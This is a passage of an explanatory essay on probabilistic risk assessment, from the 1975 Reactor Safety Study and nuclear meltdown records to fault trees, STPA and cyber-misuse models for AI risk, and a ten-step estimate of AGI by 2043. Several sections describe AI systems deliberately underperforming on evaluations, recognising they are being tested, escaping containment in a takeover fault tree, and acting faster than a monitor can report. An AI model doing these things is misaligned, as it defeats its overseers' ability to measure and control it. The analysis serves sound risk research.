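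### The numbers of the Reactor Safety Study

Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, directed the study, and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission managed it day to day. The work took three years, 60 people and about $4 million. Officials wanted the study to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely, and by 1971 aerospace engineers had developed fault-tree methods that might prove it, according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011).

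The team analyzed two reactors in detail, one of each main American type, and identified about 1,000 sequences that would melt the core. It then extended the analysis beyond the plant by combining each size of radioactive release with possible wind directions and numbers of people living downwind, which produced 140,000 combinations.

| Accident | One reactor, per year | 100 reactors, per year |
|---|---|---|
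| Core melt | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 |
| At least 10 early deaths | 1 in 3 million | 1 in 30,000 |
| At least 100 early deaths | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| At least 1,000 early deaths | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million |

The figure in the first row is much higher than the others because the team expected most core melts to kill nobody outside the plant. Much of the radioactive material would stay inside the containment or sink into the ground beneath it.

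The study's executive summary, the part most people read, presented these results in a reassuring way. It gave an accident killing 1,000 people at any of 100 reactors about the same probability as a meteor killing 1,000 people in an American city. This comparison counted only deaths soon after the accident. For an accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year, the team also expected about 170 cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, for a total in the thousands. The summary listed the cancer figure in a table separate from the meteor comparison.

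The charts carried a note that the probabilities could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. The summary said that no one could prove the list of accidents was complete, but that the team was unlikely to have missed anything important. In a later history, the NRC itself wrote that the summary had presented the probabilities "with an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty".

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

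Congressman Morris Udall complained to the NRC about the study, especially its summary. In 1977 the agency appointed a seven-member review group, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, that included past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) called the method sound and recommended using it more widely. They could not tell whether the core-melt probability was too high or too low, but they were certain that the stated uncertainty was too small.

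Lewis and colleagues criticized how Rasmussen's team estimated the probability that three neighboring control rods, which stop the chain reaction, would all fail. A single rod fails once in 10,000 times. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is one in a trillion. If 1% of single failures are really failures of all three (a beta factor of 1%), it is one in a million. The team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean, one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given about one in 2 million, 500 times as high. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the team's procedure "boggles the mind" and that the lower bound was too low to mean anything.

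The effect on the wider result was smaller. NRC staff later estimated how often the whole shutdown system would fail when needed, based on one failure in 659 reactor-years, which was discovered during a test at a German reactor. If such a fault lasts two weeks before a monthly test reveals it, the system is out of action about 0.006% of the time. That is four or five times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate, a serious error but far less than a factor of 500.

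The reviewers had several other reasons to widen the error range. The team had applied its results to 98 reactors it had not examined. Many of these lacked an automatic pump shutoff that made one kind of accident ten times less likely to melt the core. The team had also treated fires as unimportant. In March 1975, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to electrical cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and the fire disabled many supposedly independent safety systems. Operators kept the core covered with the help of a pump not meant for that use.

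Rasmussen's team had calculated a 1 in 300 chance that such a fire would melt the core. Part of this calculation assumed that four important valves had failed at random after five and a half hours and could just as easily have failed much earlier. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the valves had failed because the tank they shared ran out of compressed air. By the Rasmussen team's reasoning, a car that had just used up a full tank of gas in 250 miles would have about a 15% chance of going 500 miles on the next one.

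Some of the errors overstated the risk. The operators at Browns Ferry had improvised well, but the event trees made little allowance for improvisation. Lewis said on *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, that the estimate might well be right, and agreed with the interviewer that there was no way to measure whether it was.

In January 1979 the NRC accepted the criticism. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement in which the agency withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. Staff could still use the method to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but they could use it for absolute probabilities only where the data were good enough.

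Ten weeks later, on March 28, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The containment held, and little radioactivity escaped.

Before the Three Mile Island accident, officials had focused mostly on large pipe breaks, but the Reactor Safety Study had ranked small leaks, routine disturbances and human error among the main sources of risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained in 1978 that the NRC's research and regulation didn't reflect this ranking. The accident combined a small leak, a routine disturbance and human error, which made the disowned study look useful again.

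When the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979, the largest American reactors had accumulated only a little over 300 reactor-years of operation. If core melts occurred once per 20,000 reactor-years, as the Reactor Safety Study estimated, the chance of having one so soon was about 1.5%. At one per 4,000, the pessimistic end of the study's stated range, it was about 7%. A single accident can't establish a frequency, but this one favored the higher estimates.

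### Predicted and observed meltdowns

By March 2011, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years. The study's central estimate implies 0.7 core melts in that time, but there had been three core-melt accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima in 2011, where three reactors melted down. Some earlier reactors, several of them experimental, had also suffered fuel damage. If the accidents were independent and the central estimate applied to every reactor, the chance of three or more core-melt accidents would be about 4%.

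The observed rate is one accident per 4,800 reactor-years, or one melted core per 2,900. The number of accidents is the better measure here, because one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima and they shouldn't count as separate pieces of evidence. The observed accident rate is about four times the study's central estimate, just inside the range the study gave. The rate of melted cores is outside that range.

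The industry replies that these reactors were not all alike. The Reactor Safety Study covered American plants, while Chernobyl was a Soviet design that could become unstable at low power and had no Western-style containment. Operators and regulators also improved control rooms and operator training after Three Mile Island, and American plants bought portable pumps and generators after Fukushima. A worldwide average over 50 years is therefore weak evidence of the risk at a particular American plant today.

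This reply works for Chernobyl but only partly for Fukushima. The three reactors that melted down there were American-designed boiling-water reactors, closely related to one of the two reactors that Rasmussen's team had analyzed. The site was unusually exposed to tsunamis, but the accident followed a branch already on the simplified event tree, in which a loss of power disables everything else. The earthquake cut off the grid and caused the tsunami that flooded the diesel generators and electrical equipment. An analyst who treated those failures as independent would have multiplied two small probabilities and underestimated the risk.

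Engineers had considered tsunamis but given them too little weight. The Reactor Safety Study mentioned tidal waves but predicted that they would add little to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues listed tsunamis among the common causes to guard against.

American experience alone fits the prediction better. The predicted rate implies about 0.2 meltdowns in the more than 4,500 reactor-years of American operation, so the one that occurred is not surprising. American plants have had no meltdown since 1979, but that doesn't show that the risk is as low as one in 20,000 per reactor-year. The chance of 4,000 reactor-years without a meltdown is 82% at that rate and 37% at a rate five times as high.

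Some industry analysts argued that the study had instead overestimated the risk. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a report by the contractor Science Applications, concluded that the study's average results were most likely 12 times too high. If that correction applied to core melts, the probability of even one meltdown in the whole American record would have been only about 2%. The report also concluded that the study's error bars were too narrow by a factor of 13, so it does not support the original range. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in the journal Nuclear Technology, cited a milder industry view that the uncertainty was perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly understated".

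### How later studies handle uncertainty

The main American successor to the Reactor Safety Study was NUREG-1150, which examined five plants. The NRC, which had admitted that the review of the earlier study was inadequate, published a draft in 1989 and commissioned a peer review of it. For important quantities without good data, the team asked panels of experts for probability distributions instead of single values. It then sampled from these distributions throughout the calculation, so that disagreement among the experts widened the range of results.

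The average estimates for core damage from causes inside the plant, such as broken equipment and operator error, ranged from about 4 in a million per year at Grand Gulf in Mississippi to about 3 in 10,000 per year at Zion in Illinois. This range supports both the industry's point that plants differ and the reviewers' objection to applying results from two reactors to 98 others.

Sampling can't reveal an accident that is missing from the tree. Lewis and colleagues thought a tree could never be complete in a strict mathematical sense, and that analysts should aim to show that whatever they left out was small. Some reviewers were reassured that nobody since 1975 had found a new sequence important enough to double the estimated risk. One of them, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could add up all the known and unknown routes to a meltdown and be confident that the total was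 far below the limit set by experience.

Later analysts added fires, earthquakes and floods to their lists, and searched more systematically for causes that could disable several systems. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a frequent critic of the industry, complained that plant risk studies still assumed away real problems. For example, the studies assumed that the steel vessel around the core could not fail, although the Yankee Rowe plant in Massachusetts had closed over concern that radiation had made its vessel brittle.

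Regulators also rely less on the total than they once did. The NRC now calls its approach "risk-informed", meaning that it combines calculated probabilities with engineering judgment. It still requires backup systems and safety margins even where a calculation suggests that a plant could do without them, which offers some protection against accidents missing from the tree.

### What reactor engineers had to work with

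One advantage reactor analysts had over someone estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe was data on parts. In 1975 there were no meltdown statistics to use, but analysts could count how often valves stuck, even in coal plants, because those valves are similar enough to reactor valves to be informative. The steps in Carlsmith's chain have no comparable failure records. For example, we have no set of past civilizations in which to count how often a trillion dollars of damage by AI led to permanent disempowerment.

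A reactor's design is also fixed enough to inspect. Engineers can read the drawings, see that two pumps share a power supply, and put that connection in the tree. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) points out that nuclear engineers can specify and bound the ways a plant can fail. The most advanced AI systems, by contrast, have general abilities, operate in open-ended settings and make decisions in ways that are hard to trace. Developers also replace them every few months, so a careful tree could be out of date by the time someone finished it.

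Reactors produce many small failures for every large one. Suppose an accident requires three independent failures, each with a 1 in 100 chance. For every full accident, there will be about 10,000 cases of the first failure and 100 cases of the first two together. Analysts can use these near misses to correct the tree. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives the example of an emergency pump found to have been broken for six months. Analysts set its chance of working to zero and recalculate, which shows how much closer the plant came to a meltdown.

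AI developers have near misses too, including the warning shots Carlsmith expected. These can improve estimates of how often AI systems misbehave and how often people catch it, but they are much less informative about whether humanity could recover after losing control. Near misses are also least reliable as a warning when safeguards can fail from the same cause, because the first event to defeat one may defeat them all.

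## Event trees and fault trees applied to AI

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) uses a fault tree to show how a superintelligence could take control from humanity and cause a global disaster. Barrett and Baum drew the tree long before researchers had data to put in it. It covers only scenarios in which people build a "seed AI" that designs a more capable successor, which does the same in turn, until the result far exceeds human intelligence.

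### A fault tree without numbers

The top event in the tree is the catastrophe. It requires a superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage over humanity AND to use that advantage unsafely. Each of these requires three further conditions:

| For the AI to gain a decisive advantage | For it to use the advantage unsafely |
|---|---|
| Self-improvement can produce superintelligence | Human attempts to make its goals safe fail |
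| People create a seed AI | It doesn't make its own goals safe |
| Containment fails | Nothing deters it from acting unsafely |

At this level the tree is a six-step chain, much like Carlsmith's six premises, and a forecaster could multiply six conditional probabilities to get the probability of the top event. But the two chains end differently. Barrett and Baum assume for their model that humanity's loss of control is not in itself a catastrophe, while Carlsmith gave a 95% probability that it would be.

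Further down, the tree is less like a chain because it contains alternatives. People might create a seed AI by designing something new or by copying a human brain in software, so an OR gate joins these branches. Copying a brain requires scanning it, turning the scan into a digital model and running the model, so an AND gate joins these three steps. Most lists of alternatives end with a catch-all, such as "other seed AI". This 2016 tree has no separate branch for large language models, the basis of today's leading systems, but they could fit under a broader heading or a catch-all.

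The branch on human attempts to make the goals safe is the most detailed. It covers three approaches: proving mathematically that the goals are safe before launch, training the AI towards safe goals as it improves, and any other approach. Each can fail in five ways: nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the implementation is faulty, an adversary interferes, or something else goes wrong. Each failure can happen before or during the AI's self-improvement, which makes 3 × 5 × 2 = 30 entries at the bottom of the branch.

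Barrett and Baum also added boxes for five possible interventions: review boards for risky research, support for safety research, enhancement of human abilities, confinement of the AI, and the use of some AIs to restrain others. Arrows run from each box to the events it might affect. Review boards have a separate arrow to each way of creating a seed AI, because a board might be able to stop a large dedicated project but not an AI that emerged from the internet. An intervention's effect also depends on the type of gate. Halving the probability of one condition in an AND chain halves the whole product, but halving the probability of one branch of an OR gate reduces the total by less than half if other branches are still possible.

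Each event in the tree can only be true or false. Many of the probabilities were highly uncertain, and estimating them rigorously would have required much more research, which Barrett and Baum called an important future task.

They also didn't know how to connect some of the events. They listed four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, such as giving it safe goals and making sure its goals don't change as it improves. If any one measure is enough to make the AI safe, safety fails only when all four fail, so the gate should be an AND gate. If all four are necessary, safety fails when any one of them does, so it should be an OR gate. They labeled the gate "AND/OR?" and suggested giving each version a probability.

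The choice between an AND gate and an OR gate can matter more than any of the numbers. If each of four measures fails half the time, independently of the others, the chance that safety fails is 6% with an AND gate and 94% with an OR gate. The choice is also easy to get wrong. In the containment branch, the paper's text connects two failures with "or", then restates the point with "and". Only "and" fits the rest of the model, since an AI that becomes superintelligent but stays contained has not gained a decisive advantage.

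### Putting numbers on a cyberattack

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, proposed a coarse way to add numbers. An assessor goes through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, its access to tools and the parts of society it could affect, looking for hazards. Some hazards come from the system's competence and others from its incompetence. The assessor traces each one forward to the harm and backward from it, then estimates its likelihood with a three-step chain:

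P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

The assessor picks probability bands that span orders of magnitude, rather than exact values. This avoids false precision, but multiplication still compounds the uncertainty. If each of the three factors could be off tenfold, the product could be off a thousandfold.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) chose to model fewer scenarios in more detail. They work mainly at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to criminals and governments that use AI in cyberattacks. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gives about 560 possible scenarios, of which the team modeled nine.

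One of the nine is a criminal group that extorts money from small businesses. The expected damage per year is the product of four factors. These figures are invented to show the arithmetic:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 8% | 12% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
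| Expected damage per year | $32 million | $72 million |

AI raises the number of attempts by half and the success rate by half, so the damage rises by a factor of 2.25.

The success rate is itself the product of the conditional probabilities of the steps in an attack. The team took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of tactics that real attackers have used, and kept only those whose failure would stop the attack. They first estimated each step's probability in a world without AI, using incident reports, industry statistics and case studies, and then asked an outside expert to review the estimates.

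Murray and colleagues tested this review by falsifying three of the twelve probabilities in the small-business scenario, along with the written reasons for them. They warned the reviewer that some values might be false.

| Step | Original | Falsified | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the attackers' software | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, maybe 60% |
| Gaining greater access | 70% | 90% | A little high |
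| Collecting data | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

The reviewer objected in the right direction each time, though only mildly to the two inflated numbers. The original probabilities multiply to 32% and the falsified ones to 19%. The errors partly cancel, so someone who looked only at the product would have had less reason to be suspicious. A test on one forewarned expert shows that an expert can notice large errors in individual steps, but not that the original numbers were right.

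The team next estimates how AI changes each step's chance of success. Nobody has measured this directly, so the team relies on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for testing AI models. One of these, Cybench, consists of 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The team asks experts how likely a step is to succeed if the criminals have full use of a model and a given puzzle is the hardest that the model can reliably solve. The answers for about five puzzles of increasing difficulty give a curve, and anyone who knows a new model's score can use the curve to find a probability for that model. The team skips steps that already succeed more than 85% of the time, because AI can't raise their success rate much further.

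The evidence for some steps is very indirect. For example, neither of the two benchmarks the team used tests how well a model can manipulate people, so the experts had to infer this from its skill at technical tasks.

For each quantity in the small-business scenario, nine cybersecurity experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. They did this alone, discussed their disagreements, and then did it again. One scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so the team also asked a language model to answer in the roles of several experts. The model's probabilities for the steps were similar to the humans', but its estimates of AI's effect on the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were often lower. Its estimates also showed more certainty than the humans', especially for highly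 capable AI.

Murray and colleagues put the estimates into a Bayesian network, a diagram whose arrows show which events affect the probabilities of others. They then calculate the total with a Monte Carlo simulation, the technique Rasmussen's team used for reactors. On each run, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Using one expert per run keeps the estimates of someone who is pessimistic about every step together. The results of many runs form a distribution, which supports statements such as "there is a 10% chance that annual damage exceeds this amount".

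In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with 2025 AI models than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve every benchmark task. All four factors contributed, and none was the main cause across the scenarios. Murray, Quarks and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions.

Analysts would normally add a small probability at each gate for routes they had not thought of, but Murray and colleagues set this to zero for simplicity. Their model's success rates will therefore be too low if attackers have other ways to succeed. Barrett and Baum's earlier model included catch-all branches for such routes, but they had no numbers to put in them.

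### Stages with several routes

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach to compare the levels of danger at which different AI companies promise extra safeguards. It multiplies the probabilities of successive stages, but an attacker can pass some stages by more than one route. These stages are OR combinations, so two independent routes with 30% and 20% chances of success give a 44% chance of passing the stage.

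The paper's chain for biological misuse has six stages, two of which have alternative routes. It includes no probability estimates, but invented numbers show why the alternatives matter. If every stage has a single route with a 50% chance of success, the whole chain has a 1.6% chance. If two of the stages each have three such routes, the chance of passing each of those stages rises to 87.5%, and the chance for the whole chain rises to 4.8%, about three times as high. This assumes that the routes fail independently, since alternatives don't help if the same obstacle blocks all three.

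For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues borrowed the small-business scenario's step probabilities, which multiply to about 8.4%. Varying just two of the steps over plausible ranges moves the product between about 5% and 12%. Anterola's team left this product out of their damage estimate because a more direct measurement was available. Researchers had tested AI models on a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released in April 2026, completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts.

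The 60% and the 8.4% estimate different things. In the simulation, an AI works alone from a fixed starting point to take over a network, while the chain describes criminals extorting money from real businesses. Still, a forecaster who can run a whole sequence repeatedly and count the successes has less need to multiply guesses about the probability of each step.

The authors also had to replace Cybench. Murray, Quarks and colleagues had chosen it in 2025 partly because leading models still scored well below the maximum. By July 2026 the top score was about 93%, so the benchmark couldn't be used to tell which of the best models was more dangerous.

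Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. They present this as an illustration, since most of the inputs are their own assumptions and they ignore the use of AI for defense. The result is also proportional to an estimate that cybercrime without AI causes $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Varying that estimate alone across its interval gives added damage of $14 billion to $136 billion. They more firmly defend the conclusion that the added damage exceeds $1 billion a year, which is true at both ends of this range.

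### Why loss of control is harder to quantify

All these numbers are for misuse, in which a person uses AI to cause harm. Carlsmith's estimate is for loss of control, in which the AI itself acts against human wishes. Analysts have much less information for estimating the risk of loss of control.

Cybercriminals attack businesses every day, so analysts have records of attempts, successes and losses. A misuse model estimates how much AI changes these quantities, and new data can show that the estimate is wrong. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control to AI has no equivalent rate in a world without AI.

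Biological misuse falls in between. People could attempt an attack without AI, so it makes sense to ask how likely they would be to succeed, but successful sophisticated attacks are so rare that their base rate is effectively zero. Anterola and colleagues give no overall figure for this risk because nobody could check it against outcomes. AI that automates AI research could make loss of control more likely, but it has no historical precedent, so they don't model a chain for it. Instead, they suggest monitoring the speed of progress and treating a model as dangerous if it makes AI advance at least five times faster than the previous trend for three months.

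Cyber analysts can also use the catalog of attackers' tactics to help decide what the steps should be. Jackson and colleagues point out that loss of control has no such catalog, and no past cases for checking whether a list of scenarios is complete.

Benchmark scores may be less reliable too. An AI trying to escape human control has a reason to hide its abilities during tests. If a model deliberately does badly, every probability that depends on its scores will be too low. This is a common-cause failure in the evidence. Murray and colleagues warn that this possibility could matter more than any other parameter in their models. Deliberate underperformance also affects estimates of misuse, but loss-of-control scenarios often assume the behavior that would make the scores misleading.

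Murray and colleagues nevertheless expect their method to work for loss of control, because it also involves an actor, a sequence of steps and measurable harm, but they have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. Listing the steps doesn't guarantee usable probabilities for them. Carlsmith's reviewers all used the same six premises, but their estimates of the probability of permanent disempowerment ranged from under 1% to 95%.

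### Accidents in which no part fails

Some safety engineers have a more basic objection to trees. A fault tree traces an accident to the failure of particular parts, but an accident can also happen when every part works as designed and the parts interact badly.

Suppose an AI agent manages a company's servers. A monitoring program reports on the agent's activity every ten minutes, as specified, and an engineer reads each report promptly and can order the agent to stop. One day the agent does irreversible damage in two minutes. Neither the monitor nor the engineer has failed, so a tree that covers only whether each of them works will omit this accident.

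Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed an alternative called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as the result of inadequate control. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes its four stages. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states, called hazards, that could lead to them. They then map what controls each process, whether a person, a team, a computer program or another AI. Next, they ask how each control action could become unsafe. For instance, an order to stop the agent is unsafe if it comes too late or doesn't last long enough. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe action.

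*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) notes that unsafe actions involving timing or duration could be especially hard to overcome because AI can act much faster than its human controllers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) identifies eight hazards and reverses them to get requirements for designers to avoid them. One is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the capabilities and autonomy of the AI in use.

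STPA produces a list of hazards, unsafe actions and their causes, but no probabilities to multiply or add. Many of the flaws it finds don't have a failure rate in the way that a pump does. The ten-minute reporting interval, for example, is too long whenever the agent acts quickly, rather than once in every 1,000 uses. A developer can shorten the interval without knowing how likely the accident was, but STPA doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the overall risk is 1% or 40%.

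The objection applies more to how analysts use trees than to trees themselves. Once analysts have thought of the late order, they can add it to a tree and estimate how often it would matter, so STPA can help find missing branches. Feedback is harder to add. If a quiet month leads a company to relax its monitoring, and relaxed monitoring changes how the agent behaves, the causes form a loop. Fault trees don't allow loops, and Jackson and colleagues note that standard Bayesian networks don't either.

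### What modelers still lack

Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts and published a list of unsolved problems in 2026. One problem is that most current models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI that is better at one step of an attack is probably better at the others too. Modeling these dependencies quickly becomes laborious, since five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Each dependency also needs its own estimate, which can add as much uncertainty as it removes.

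Current models also describe a single moment, but defenders respond during an attack, attackers change tactics, and both sides get new tools within months. Modelers could include these changes, which would require many more parameters, or keep their models simple and update them often. Participants doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

Another problem is that a set of nine scenarios leaves out the harm from all the others, so participants thought many current estimates were lower bounds. A lower bound can help a company decide which safeguard to improve first, but it can't show that a system is safe enough to release. Nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough. Adding detail to each scenario wouldn't solve this, and participants worried that where data are poor, it would only make the results look more accurate than they are.

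The hardest problem may be checking whether a model is right. Insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods, but the catastrophes in AI risk models have never happened, and the point of the models is to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing one part at a time. For example, researchers could measure how much AI helps novices with a single step of an attack and compare the result with the model's estimate. They could also vary the uncertain inputs to see how much the overall estimate changes. If it barely changes, errors in those inputs matter less, but the model's steps could still be wrong.

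Until better data exist, modelers depend on expert judgment, but few people know enough about both AI and the relevant danger. Using AI systems to simulate experts is cheaper, but it makes the process partly circular because AI systems then estimate the risk from AI systems. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models might recognize that they are being evaluated and bias their answers.

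Participants broadly agreed that the field should develop several models with different structures instead of a single best one. Two models might give very different estimates of the expected damage but rank the possible safeguards in the same order, which could be enough to choose among the safeguards. Comparing models whose results differ can reveal which assumptions matter most. Modelers can be more confident in a result that several models share, unless all the models leave out the same route to disaster.

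## The ten-step estimate that transformative AI by 2043 is less than 1% likely

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, which had published Carlsmith's report, held an essay contest about the future of AI. One question was how likely artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities about as broad as a human's, was to arrive by 2043. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten conditional probabilities and got 0.4%. Their chain ends once the technology exists, roughly where Carlsmith's first premise ends, and does not estimate whether the technology is dangerous.

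Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI, and both expected enormous progress in AI over the next 20 years. Their estimate is so low partly because the contest's definition of AGI was so demanding. It required AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took to mean $25 an hour. An AI that outdid every scientist but cost $1,000 an hour would not qualify, nor would a cheap one that could do any office job but not physical work such as plumbing.

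They called AI that meets this definition transformative. Carlsmith's threshold was far lower, since an APS system has to beat the best humans at only some important tasks. His 65% by 2070 and their 0.4% by 2043 are therefore estimates for different kinds of AI as well as different dates.

### The ten steps

| Step, given the ones above | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
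| 2. AI can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| 3. Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| 4. Companies mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% | 2.3% |
| 5. Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| 6. Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| 7. AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| 8. Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
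| 9. Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| 10. Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The first step is about algorithms that could learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computing power. Sanders defended the 60% estimate for this step in an online discussion of the paper. He argued that twenty years is not long, that easier problems were taking longer, and that AI scientists had often been overconfident. He thought higher numbers were reasonable but struggled to justify anything near 100%.

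An AI with good algorithms could still learn slowly. A program can become superhuman at the board game Go within days because a computer can simulate games and work out who won. Street simulations are imperfect and crashes are expensive, so self-driving car companies have to collect data with real cars and human supervisors. Sanders expected many jobs to be more like driving than like Go. He found it hard to imagine an AI becoming the world's best swimming instructor by practicing on huge numbers of children at once. Slow learning also matters more if AGI arrives late, because if people invented it in 2038, they would have only about four years to train it for nearly every job.

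The lowest probability, 16%, is for AGI costing less than $25 an hour to run. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ basic calculations per second. They based this partly on the computing needed to imitate a single neuron's behavior. Early AGI might be much more or less efficient than a brain, so they considered needs from 10¹⁶ to 10²⁵ calculations per second and averaged the chance of getting below $25 an hour over that range.

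The definition requires the robot step because many jobs are physical. Human bodies repair themselves, last for decades, use little energy and have excellent sensors. Sanders pointed out that many people would operate a robot remotely for $1 an hour, yet companies rarely hire them. This suggests that robots are held back by more than a lack of intelligence, which those workers could already supply.

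The authors' 46% for chips and power is based on the assumption that a world on its way to transformative AI would build factories and power plants much faster than people did in 2023. Without that assumption, their figure would have been far lower. They did not assume help from AGI itself at this step. Sanders mentioned that training an early AGI might take between 3 × 10³⁰ and 3 × 10³⁵ calculations, and it couldn't help build the factories needed for its own training.

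The last five probabilities are easy to misread. The 70% for war, for instance, is the chance that war doesn't delay transformative AI past 2043, not the chance that war is avoided. The authors put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and worried most about an invasion of Taiwan, where TSMC made all of the most advanced AI chips. They gave a severe depression a 10% chance over 20 years and assumed about half of such depressions would delay transformative AI past 2043. The 90% chance of avoiding an AI-caused delay allows for the possibility that a superintelligent but expensive AI warns people to slow down.

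### Which steps lower the total most

The cost step alone divides the running product by more than six. The table shows what happens to the total if each change is made separately:

| Change | New total |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40% |
| Cost certain to fall far enough | 2.5% |
| Fast learning certain | 1.0% |
| Chips and power certain | 0.87% |
| Algorithms certain | 0.67% |
| Robots certain | 0.67% |
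| No derailments of any kind | 1.1% |

Raising any one probability to 100% would still leave the total below 3%. To reach 10%, the ten probabilities would need a geometric mean of about 79%, compared with about 58% in the paper. If the five derailment probabilities stayed the same, the first five would need a geometric mean of 77%. Setting cost, learning, and chips and power all to 100% would also be enough, giving a total of 13.6%.

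Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invited readers to enter their own numbers and predicted that they would find it difficult to get above 10%. They admitted that this was "by construction", since multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low result. They said such a framework could be unfair if it ignored parallel routes to the same outcome or used probabilities that weren't fully conditional, but believed they had avoided both problems. Most later objections were about one of these problems, along with the general charge that the paper was an example of the multiple-stage fallacy.

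The definition also affects how relevant the result is to catastrophe. One commenter noted that the contest's organizers were mainly interested in AI as an existential threat, and an AI could be a threat without being cheap or having robots. Removing the cost and robot steps raises the total to 4.2%, and removing the chip and power steps as well raises it to 9.0%. Both totals keep the other probabilities unchanged, although a weaker requirement would presumably raise some of them.

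### Whether every step is necessary

The most detailed criticism came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He couldn't tell what some of the probabilities referred to. A step for algorithms makes sense only if it specifies how much computing power the algorithms may use, because better algorithms and more computing power can substitute for each other. He guessed that 2013 methods could do almost anything AI did in 2023, given vastly more computing power and some adjustment.

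Another commenter took this to an extreme, imagining physically impossible chips that could do 10⁵⁰ calculations per second. The commenter thought that using them to train a giant model on all human data and every computer game would have an 80% chance of producing AGI with 2023 algorithms and a 50% chance with 2013 algorithms. Sanders put the chance of success on a first try at 0.0%, rounded to the nearest tenth of a percent. If the commenter is right, the world probably already had the algorithms it needed in 2023 but lacked cheap computing, which the estimate counts as a separate step.

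Christiano illustrated the problem with sums of random quantities. Suppose five things contribute to progress, and each is independently as likely to go better than expected as worse. The chance that all five go better is 1 in 32, or about 3%. But the chance that their total is better than expected is 50%, because a very good result in one area can make up for a bad one in another. Conditional probabilities don't solve this problem. They would give the correct probability that all five go well, but AI might succeed even if some go badly.

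He later withdrew part of the criticism. The cost step does allow for software much more efficient than the brain, so better software can make up for expensive chips within that step. But he still didn't understand what the separate probabilities for algorithms and learning speed added. Sanders replied that the probabilities were conditional, and that he and his co-author had never assumed AI would be no better than a brain. The reply answers the charge that they ignored efficient software, but doesn't explain why success on one step couldn't offset a shortfall on another.

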